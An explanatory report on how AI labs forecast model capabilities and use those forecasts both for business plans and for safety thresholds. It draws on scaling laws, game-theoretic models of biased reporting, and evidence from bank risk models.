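# Capability forecasts inside AI labs and their double use for safety thresholds and business plans

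## What labs forecast and the two uses they make of it

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, make capability forecasts, which are estimates of what their next models will be able to do before those models exist. A forecast can be about a level of performance ("the next model will solve 80% of these problems") or a date ("models will run routine experiments without help by next summer"). Labs make these forecasts because they have to commit resources early, such as by reserving data centres long before they can use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

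Two groups inside a lab use capability forecasts. Finance and product staff use them to decide how much computing power ("compute") to buy, what to sell and what to tell investors. Safety staff use them to decide when to test for dangerous abilities and when stronger safeguards have to be ready. Both groups want to know what the model will be able to do and when, but they are hurt by different forecasting errors.

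### Training, loss and scaling laws

Labs build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into a product. Developers show it worked examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a program that passes its tests.

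Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a one-in-four chance, the error is ln 4, or about 1.39; if it was certain of that token, the error is zero. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average error over a long test text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

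Forecasters like loss because it falls regularly as training scales up. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates compute, data or model size to loss or task performance. A common form is L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, b is a negative number and c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. If b were −0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and a ten-thousandfold increase would cut it by about 37%. Researchers can therefore train a few cheap models, fit the three constants and predict the loss of an expensive one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they are empirical and may break down beyond the tested range.

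Both sets of readers care less about loss itself than about downstream capability, meaning performance on real tasks or on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Loss is an imperfect guide to it. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the training data define a curve of capabilities, the loss picks a point on that curve, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach it. As long as the mix of data stays the same, models with equal loss have similar abilities even when their sizes differ. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that as overall loss falls smoothly, performance improves steadily on some tasks, plateaus on others and worsens on a few. Later training loosens the link further, since it can leave models with similar pretraining compute far apart in performance, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language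 Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

Some researchers therefore forecast benchmark performance without first predicting the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) derives scaling laws from the benchmark scores of many existing models, without training new ones.

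In safety work, elicitation means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most that a model can do in a test. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or some other action. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of them use capability thresholds.

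### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an early public example of a lab checking forecasts against a finished model. OpenAI made the forecasts for an engineering reason. A training run as large as GPT-4's leaves little room to try different settings, so the team wanted methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale.

One prediction was of GPT-4's final loss. The team trained small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula given above to their losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value.

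The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems in Python, and here the small models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not extrapolate the headline score. It worked with the pass rate on each problem, meaning the share of a model's attempts that succeed, and found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

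Here α and k are positive constants, and E is the average over the problems. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate climbs towards 100%. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is the same size as a rise from 40% to 80%, so progress is visible even while small models still fail nearly every time.

The method requires every small model to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The team left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

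The omission of the hardest problems probably matters more to a safety team than the miss on the easiest. Safety staff most want to know what a new model will do that no smaller model can do at all, and a method that extrapolates from small models' occasional successes can't forecast that. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at the task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

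OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for forecasting capabilities. It wrote that knowing a model's abilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment", and it hoped that registering predictions before large runs would become a common goal in the field. In the same document, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing both competition and safety. The graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders could see how well the curve fitted but could not reproduce the forecast.

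A forecast of loss now predicts less about the finished product than it did for GPT-4. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. A correct technical forecast also does not guarantee a good product. The report cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved in line with scaling laws.

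### One forecast, followed through a lab

Suppose researchers at a hypothetical lab forecast in January that the model due in the autumn will be able to do a week of software work unaided.

A forecast that AI will do "a week of work" has to specify the kind of work and how often the model must succeed. These choices make a large difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared two kinds of estimate of the longest task that AI can complete 80% of the time. One extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, to METR's benchmark of task lengths. The other uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a 40-hour week on benchmark tasks corresponds to a little over an hour of the company's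 own work. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real projects, so part of the gap may reflect two meanings of "a week of work" rather than a failed prediction. Even so, a finance department that confused the two would order far too much.

If the researchers mean real work, finance staff start with the compute bill, since a model that works for days on one request uses far more computing power per customer than one that answers questions. They increase the order for next year's data centres. The product team drops its plan for a better code-completion tool and designs a service that takes on whole projects for customers. It prices the service against a programmer's weekly pay instead of the usual chatbot subscription. The chief executive repeats the forecast to investors, who will have to pay for the data centres.

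The safety team is concerned that a model that can build software for a week can probably also look for weaknesses in other people's software and do part of the lab's own research. Cyberattacks, automated AI research and biological weapons are the dangers that METR found most often in the published policies. The team has to decide when and how thoroughly to test the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading labs, describes how staff try to identify in advance the training runs that may bring a large jump in ability. They look at the expected compute, improvements in method, and whether the company plans the model as a major launch. Planning a major launch is a product decision, so the business plan already affects the safety forecast.

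A model that staff expect to be a small step gets a light check, mostly with automated benchmarks, which takes days. A model near a threshold gets deeper tests, which take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early results are worrying. A lab that will run these tests in September needs a forecast in January so that it has time to write harder tests, find outside experts, and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief can copy weights during training, so the invented lab needs the stronger security in place by summer, even though its tests fall in early autumn.

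### What each mistake costs

A forecast can miss in either direction, and each miss costs the two users something different.

| | Too high: the ability comes later or weaker than forecast | Too low: the ability comes sooner or stronger than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Business planning | The lab pays for compute that it cannot fill, and its planned product is not ready | The lab turns customers away or takes compute from research |
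| Safety planning | Money and staff go into safeguards that nobody needs yet, and releases may slip | The model has the ability before the tests, safeguards and security are ready |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the use of forecasts in business planning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year, a pace that would take it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Compute takes a year or two to reserve and build. Amodei said that a company that bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and then took in $800 billion would go bankrupt, and that a company could also go bankrupt if it correctly predicted what AI would do but got the timing wrong by a year. He guessed that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, but he would not be surprised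 to be off by a year or two. His forecast could therefore be wrong by enough to bankrupt a company that bought compute based on it.

A lab that orders too little compute may be very profitable for a while, but serving customers uses compute that its researchers need. In May 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis (Fortune, 2026). The company ran short of compute and turned to a rival, Elon Musk, for capacity. Strictly, this was an error in forecasting demand, which depends only partly on capability.

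The harm from a wrong forecast is harder to put in dollars on the safety side. A forecast that is too high can delay a release for tests that prove unnecessary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such delays risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. A forecast that is too low is more troubling, because staff who expect a small improvement plan lighter tests, which are less likely to expose the error. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls the science of capability prediction "nascent", describes two partial remedies. Some labs run lightweight benchmarks during training to catch an unexpected jump, and some put safeguards in place that would suffice across the whole range of plausible outcomes.

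Caution leads people buying compute to lean towards the low end of the evidence and safety planners to lean towards the high end. But when a lab is raising money, a high forecast helps it sell shares, even if a low one would lead to a safer compute order.

### Forecast, measurement and target

When people in a lab say "the model does a week of software work", they can be stating a forecast, a measurement or a target. In January, before the model is finished, it is a forecast. In October, when testers give the finished model a set of week-long tasks and count the successes, it is a measurement. It is also a target if the head of product has meanwhile written it into the annual plan and told the researchers to deliver it.

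Capability measurements depend on how well testers elicit what a model can do, so a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. If the testers failed, a forecast fitted to those scores will be too low. Seven of the twelve safety policies that METR compared address this by committing labs to elicit a model's full capabilities.

Targets cause a different problem, because a lab can act to make its own forecast come true. It can move compute and staff to work on the promised ability. It can also train on problems that resemble the benchmark, in which case the score may rise faster than the ability. Dates are especially easy to influence, because when a model of a given strength arrives depends partly on how much compute the lab buys, and the lab decides that partly on the forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its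 models since GPT-3.5, again on a test set from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Extending the earlier trend would have forecast too little progress. A trend over time also mixes what the technology allows with what the company chose to spend, whereas a scaling law in compute separates them.

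A capability threshold, by contrast, is a line that the lab draws, and staff compare both forecasts and measurements with it. But the people who draw it often work for the same company that has sold a product, ordered data centres and raised money on the expectation that its models will soon be more capable. Does this double use make capability forecasts more or less accurate, and does it affect what labs disclose about them and where labs draw their safety thresholds?

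## Theory: what happens to a forecast that serves two users

Double use can cause trouble even when everyone at a lab is honest. Suppose the forecasters believe that an ability is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 months, which means a 10% chance that it arrives within 2 months, 50% within 10 and 75% within 15. Finance staff must use this forecast to choose a date for having data centres ready, and safety staff must use it to choose a date for having safeguards ready. Because a wrong date would harm the two plans to different degrees, one date may not suit both.

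### Honest forecasts and unequal costs

Let h be the cost of each month that preparations stand ready before the ability arrives, and l the cost of each month that they are late. Let F be the probability that the ability has arrived by the planned date. Now consider moving that date back slightly. If the ability has not yet arrived, which has probability 1 − F, the delay saves h per month. If it has arrived, the delay costs l per month. Delay pays until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

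F × l = (1 − F) × h, so F = h/(h + l)

When being late and being early are equally bad, F is one half and the best date is the median. When being late is nine times as bad as being early, F is one tenth and the best date is the 10th percentile, which is 2 months away in the example. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows more generally that if losses grow in a straight line on each side of the truth, but at different rates, the best single number is a quantile, a value that the outcome has a fixed chance of falling below. Electricity markets use the same rule. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), traders placing bids and operators holding reserves each need the quantile that matches their own ratio of costs.

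Suppose each month of being early costs the safety team $1 million and each month of being late costs it $9 million, while finance loses $3 million for each month of idle data centres and $1 million for each month of shortage. The table gives the expected costs, in millions of dollars, if both groups have to use the same date.

| Shared date | Safety | Finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (best for safety) | 9.0 | 24.4 | 33.4 |
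| 6 months (lowest total) | 13.0 | 15.6 | 28.6 |
| 10 months (the median) | 25.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| 15 months (best for finance) | 51.3 | 7.5 | 58.8 |

If each group instead takes its own date from the same distribution, safety's loss is 9.0 and finance's is 7.5, for a total of 16.5. Even the best shared date gives a much larger total loss. The two groups in this example agree about AI, so the extra loss comes entirely from reducing the distribution to one number. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the full distribution as the forecast and any single number taken from it as a decision that depends on someone's losses.

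Single-number forecasts are also hard to grade. If a lab says "late 2027" without saying whether it means the median, the mean or a cautious early date, nobody can tell how to score it. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process that generated the prices, an optimist who always said 5 and a pessimist who always said 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, and the optimist did best on error relative to the forecast. A lab could likewise make a poor forecast look good by choosing its error measure after seeing the outcome.

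The quantile rule depends on losses growing steadily by the month, but some of a lab's losses, such as bankruptcy or the theft of a model's weights, come all at once. These losses change each group's best date, but both groups can still calculate that date from the shared distribution.

### Shading a report

Shading means moving a reported forecast away from one's real belief because of what the report will cause. The usual protection is a proper scoring rule, a way of paying forecasters under which they expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule is the quadratic or Brier score. A forecaster reports a probability r that an event will happen, and then pays a penalty of (r − 1)² if it happens and r² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real belief is p, the expected penalty is

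p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster minimises the penalty by setting r equal to p. Now add a benefit b for each unit of reported probability, perhaps because higher forecasts bring in investment. The forecaster then maximises br − (r − p)² − p(1 − p). Setting the derivative b − 2(r − p) to zero gives

r = p + b/2

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. A positive b raises the report and a negative b lowers it.

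Suppose a lab begins expensive security work once its forecasters put at least a 20% chance on the next model crossing a threshold for cyberattacks. The forecasters believe the chance is 24%. The security work would delay a launch they care about, so b is −0.1 and they report 19%, which is too low to trigger the work. Their expected penalty rises only from 0.1824 to 0.1849. An auditor comparing reports with outcomes would need roughly 290 similar forecasts before a gap between 19% and 24% reached two standard errors, and no lab trains that many frontier models.

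The incentive may also be a fixed benefit B that the forecasters gain only if the report stays under the trigger. They lose (p − 0.2)² by moving the report from their belief p to just under 20%, so they do it whenever that loss is less than B. If B is 0.01, they report every belief between 20% and 30% as just under 20%, and they report all other beliefs honestly. Their record would look good overall, but their reports would be wrong for beliefs just above the trigger, where the error changes the decision.

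Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied forecasters who have a stake in the decision that follows, such as a manager who misstates demand for a product to steer research money towards her own division. He found that the incentive to misreport is greatest where a small change in the forecast would change the decision. His remedy is to adjust the forecaster's pay to cancel the stake. If the employer knows the stake only to within some margin δ, the most a forecaster can gain by misreporting is 2δ. Keeping the decision threshold secret weakens the incentive but does not remove it, and a lab that publishes its thresholds cannot use this method.

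Boutilier also argues that a small misreport at a decision boundary does little damage, because the decision-maker is indifferent between the two choices there. This seems less reassuring for safety thresholds, because a lab may be nearly indifferent between starting safeguards at 19% and at 24%, even though the difference matters to the people the safeguards protect.

The shading formula assumes a forecaster who cares only about the average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a scoring rule that is proper for that forecaster may not be proper for one who dislikes risk. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that people who put too much weight on the present can also gain by misreporting. This matters for a lab whose funding round closes this spring but whose forecast resolves in two years. The formula also assumes that somebody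 scores the forecast. If accuracy has only weight w in the forecaster's pay, the best report becomes p + b/(2w), and the shading grows without limit as w approaches zero.

### Talking to investors and regulators at once

An unscored forecast is what economists call cheap talk, a claim that the speaker can make without penalty and that nobody can verify at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk with one listener in 1982. According to *The Confidence Game* (2026), they found that talk conveys less as the speaker's and listener's aims diverge, until it conveys nothing. A lab's forecast, however, usually has more than one listener.

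*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a second listener. In its model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, and each listener chooses between two actions. With one listener, honest talk is possible only if the speaker's gain from having the truth believed is at least zero in each state. When both listeners hear the same public claim, the speaker's gains from the two are added together, and only the total has to be at least zero in each state.

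In this example, a lab knows whether a very powerful model is near ("fast") or distant ("slow"). The invented numbers below show how much the lab gains when a listener believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| True state | Investors | Regulators | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Slow | −2 | +4 | +2 |

If the lab gives its forecast to each audience privately, investors can't trust it, because the lab would tell them "fast" even when the truth was slow. Regulators can't trust it either, because the lab would always tell them "slow". If the lab gives both audiences the same public forecast, it does best by telling the truth, whether progress is fast or slow. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and their example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

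Changing a single payoff can remove this discipline. If the investors' −2 became −6, the total in the slow state would be −2, so the lab would say "fast" whatever the truth and neither audience would learn anything. Discipline also requires the gains to change with the truth. If hype were always worth 5 and calming regulators always worth 3, the lab would always choose hype. It is plausible that the gains do change to some extent, since money raised on a false forecast can end up in data centres that the lab can't fill, and safeguards are a better use of money when the danger is real. Nobody has measured whether those differences are large enough at any lab.

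A second audience can also destroy existing credibility, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose the lab's leaders gain 2 in either state when their own safety staff know the truth, so the staff can believe them in a private meeting. Now suppose investors hear the same statement, and the leaders gain 5 if investors believe "fast" when the state is slow. Honesty in the slow state then leaves the leaders 3 worse off, so they say "fast" in both states and the safety staff learn nothing. If misleading investors gained them only 1, honesty would leave them 1 better off, and they would tell investors the truth because the safety staff were also listening. A lab in the first situation can protect its safety planning by keeping a separate internal forecast, but only as long as staff don't expect executives to quote that forecast to investors.

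The lab may also prefer to say nothing precise. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom will stay in their jobs as long as neither knows who will get it. A lab is in a similar position if, given what they already believe, investors will fund it and regulators will leave it alone, but any credible forecast would make it lose either the funding or the regulators' restraint. With the numbers in the table, the lab would then do better in both states by staying silent than by forecasting honestly.

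Experiments give the theory some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory. Speakers conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest talk, and adding a listener changed communication between the speaker and the original listener. But some of the theory's results depend on the model's details. In the two-state model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of speaker and found cases where private talk was informative but no public talk was credible. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which a lab that forecasts every year presumably cares about.

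### When rivals are listening

A lab can make its forecast more believable by showing evidence, such as early test results or a description of a new training method, but its rivals may learn something they can use. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, modelled firms in a research race that can convince financiers only through disclosures that also help their competitors. In an earlier version under the same title, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980) argued that a firm must either explain its prospects to investors and competitors alike or sell its shares for less than they are worth.

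Their answer is partial disclosure, in which the firm gives away some of its knowledge and investors judge its prospects by how much it gives away. This is more credible than cheap talk because the firm gives up something valuable. For a lab, it implies that the public evidence behind a forecast will tend to leave out commercial secrets, and that the lab will disclose more when it needs outside money. Investors may still learn little. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied firms whose financing terms a competitor can also see. In many cases, the only reasonable outcomes had strong and weak firms choosing the same terms, so the terms revealed nothing.

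Safety warnings raise the same problem. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from this episode, though he notes that public records can't establish whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. In his model, a lab with verified evidence of a dangerous ability can publish it. Defenders then fix the weakness, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced labs in the model have the most to lose when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often.

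In Ding's worked example, 18% of the advanced labs with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Larger rewards for reporting produce more warnings, but if the reward is high enough, the rival always accelerates and the risk of an accident rises. A confidential channel to defenders works better. With one, 31% of the advanced labs report either publicly or confidentially, and the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and his warnings are verified facts, which a forecast cannot be. But the same reasoning should apply to any forecast that rivals take as a sign of progress, which suggests that a regulator would learn more if labs filed their forecasts confidentially.

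### Forecasts that change their own outcome

So far, the forecast has changed what people do but not whether it comes true. Some safeguards can also change whether it comes true. If a lab responds to a forecast by removing biology texts from the training data or postponing the training run, it changes the ability it was forecasting. Better security reduces the harm that might follow but leaves the model's abilities unchanged.

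Suppose a lab will filter its data only if the reported chance that its model will cross a biological threshold is above 50%. Suppose also that filtering always works and that the model will certainly cross without it. No report can then be correct, because a report above 50% leads the lab to filter, which stops the model from crossing, while any other report leads it not to filter, so the model crosses. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example of the same form, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to the social distancing that prevents them.

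If the response is gradual, a correct report can exist and the scoring rule can still reward a different one. Suppose the true chance of crossing is 0.4 − 0.5r, where r is the reported chance, because higher reports lead to more filtering, which lowers the risk. A report of about 27% is then correct, because it produces a true chance of 27%. But the expected Brier penalty is 0.4 − 1.3r + 2r², which is lowest at r = 32.5%, where the true chance is about 24%. The forecaster gets a better expected score by exaggerating the danger, because the extra filtering makes the outcome easier to predict.

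In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule. The best-scoring report can differ from the forecaster's belief, and under fairly mild assumptions the two almost never match. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that bring the best report as close to the forecaster's belief as they liked, provided that the forecast has only limited influence. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

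Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct if published. A lab that raises money on a forecast and buys the compute that fulfils it may also have several correct forecasts to choose from. It could pick the most profitable one and still have an excellent record of accuracy.

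One remedy is to forecast each branch separately, for example a 90% chance of crossing with the full training data and 15% with filtered data. Boeken and colleagues show that this makes a correct forecast possible again if the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which branch the lab chooses. Scoring is still difficult because the lab takes only one branch and never sees the outcome of the other. A forecaster can also score better by steering the lab towards whichever branch is easier to predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considers adding audits that are more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from what the forecaster believes. An auditor would need evidence of that belief, such as internal messages or earlier drafts.

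### Which way the incentives push

Investors reward high forecasts, at least while a lab is raising money. Costly safeguards and the prospect of regulation give the lab a reason to forecast low. A safety team that needs a bigger budget has a reason to bias its forecasts slightly upwards. Competition could push forecasts either way. In Ding's model, a sign of progress makes a competitor speed up, which is a reason to sound modest, but he notes that a lead too large to close would discourage the competitor instead.

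If a lab had to give everyone the same forecast, some of these pressures would cancel out. In the shading formula, an investor benefit of 0.10 and a safeguard cost of 0.06 leave b at 0.04, so the report is only 2 percentage points too high. But labs can usually forecast different things for different people. Investors want to know when AI will transform the economy, while a safety policy depends on whether the next model will cross a particular threshold. A lab can predict rapid economic change and also predict that its next model will stay below the threshold, and an outsider will struggle to show that the two forecasts conflict. The most likely result of double use is probably that broad forecasts are too high, while estimates near a threshold are biased to fall just below it.

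None of these theories can predict how large either bias is, because that depends on how much the people who write the forecasts value investors, safeguards and accuracy, and the theories take those values as given. Most of them also treat the lab as a single person with one belief, but in practice researchers, lawyers and executives may all edit the same estimate.

An outsider can't tell from the record of hits and misses alone whether a forecast date was too early because of caution or exaggeration. A safety team that honestly plans for the 10th percentile will see the ability arrive after its date nine times out of ten, and a company that exaggerates to investors will also see abilities arrive later than it said. To tell them apart, the outsider would need the whole probability distribution, written down before anyone knew which decision it would trigger.

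## Comparable industries: when one estimate served both business and regulator

Banks have faced a version of double use since 2007. A large bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, uses those estimates to make lending decisions, and reports them to a supervisor. The rules then convert the estimates into a minimum safety margin. Because each bank makes thousands of these estimates and learns within a year whether each borrower defaulted, shading in the estimates is much easier to measure at banks than at AI labs.

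### The Basel rules and the use test

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, set minimum capital as a percentage of a bank's loans, with each loan weighted by category. Ordinary company loans all had the same weight, so a bank could lend to a riskier company at a higher interest rate without holding more capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks calculate the weights from their own risk estimates once supervisors had approved their models.

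The main estimate is the probability that a company will default within the next year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives an example of how this estimate affects the capital a bank must hold. For a company with a reported probability of 0.38%, the bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. If the correct probability is 0.54%, it should hold €6.09. Banks usually want to hold less capital, so they gain from a low estimate.

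The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that wrote the rules, foresaw this problem. It required the estimates to also play an "essential role" in approving loans, managing risk and dividing capital among the bank's businesses (*The IRB Use Test*, 2006). Supervisors would not accept estimates that a bank made only for them. The committee reasoned that a bank has an incentive to report low numbers if nobody inside it relies on them, but has its own reasons to keep them accurate if it also uses them to make loans. In terms of the shading model, the use test is meant to raise the weight the bank puts on accuracy. An AI lab could likewise defend double use by arguing that a forecast on which it has bet billions of dollars deserves more trust than one written only for a safety report.

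As an exception to the test, a bank may use different estimates for different purposes if it documents the differences and shows that they are reasonable. To price a five-year loan, for example, it needs the risk of default over five years, while the capital formula uses the risk over one year. The exception is sensible, but it means the bank may lend on a different estimate from the one its supervisor sees. The current guidelines, in the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), keep both the test and the exception.

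### What German banks reported and what they charged

Behn and colleagues studied loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen to use their own models. Supervisors approved those models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same banks were estimating default risk for some loans where the estimates determined how much capital the bank needed and for others where they did not yet affect it.

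| | Estimates set the capital requirement | Estimates did not yet count |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates were about a third too low where they counted and slightly too high where they didn't. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests that they knew more than they reported. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers worked them out from repayment patterns and company accounts for a smaller sample of about 11,800 observations.

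Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, the researchers looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one whose estimate counted and one whose estimate did not. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that counted were 22 to 29% lower. Both banks were estimating the same event, since a company that defaults on one loan is normally treated as in default on all of them.

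The bias was also larger where banks had more to gain from it. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same company, while reports from the best-capitalised banks did not understate the risk. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in their estimates reduces required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average reported probability was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Behn and colleagues calculated that, across all loans whose estimates counted toward capital requirements, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The quarter with the lowest estimates accounted for €24.4 billion of that.

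Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their old estimates, a change supervisors would have noticed. The bias was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable judgements that the approved models accepted as inputs, such as doubts about a company's managers.

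The low estimates may have a more innocent explanation, the winner's curse. If several banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a company's risk, the most optimistic bank is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimates for loans that are actually made will be too low on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but a bank that believed its own optimistic estimate would have had no reason to charge a higher rate. A lab could have the same problem if its executives hear forecasts from several research teams and fund the most optimistic one.

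The models that set capital requirements were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low. A lab could similarly be good at predicting which of two models will be stronger and still be wrong about whether either will reach a capability threshold.

Supervisors would approve these banks' models only after the banks showed that they had used them internally for at least three years. Commercial use therefore did not prevent the bias. It may have reduced it, but the study cannot test this because it has no comparison group of banks exempt from the use test. Supervisors could also order changes to a model, but they examined models one at a time and did not see the interest rates.

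### Different banks, same borrower

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) looked for the same behaviour in the United States. Several banks often share one large loan, and since 2009 US regulators have collected each large bank's own risk estimates for such loans. The study covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they took the median estimate of the probability of default and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it. The lowest bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and the highest bank's averaged 69% above.

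Banks with less capital again reported less risk. For each percentage point by which a bank's main capital ratio was lower, its reported probability of default was about 0.07 points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little and plenty of capital reached about one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by a third. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so permanent differences in boldness between banks can't fully explain it. It was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, for which there is more public information and less room for judgement.

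They also compared the estimates with loan prices at the eight banks with enough data. Banks with less capital charged more interest per unit of reported risk, and their reported risk explained less of the variation in their prices. These banks apparently set prices using information they had left out of their estimates.

The median of other banks' estimates can also be wrong, though, and some of the disagreement was probably honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found large differences among nine US banks, but only a few gave systematically high or low estimates. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link disagreement about the same borrower to differences in banks' credit models, incentives and private information.

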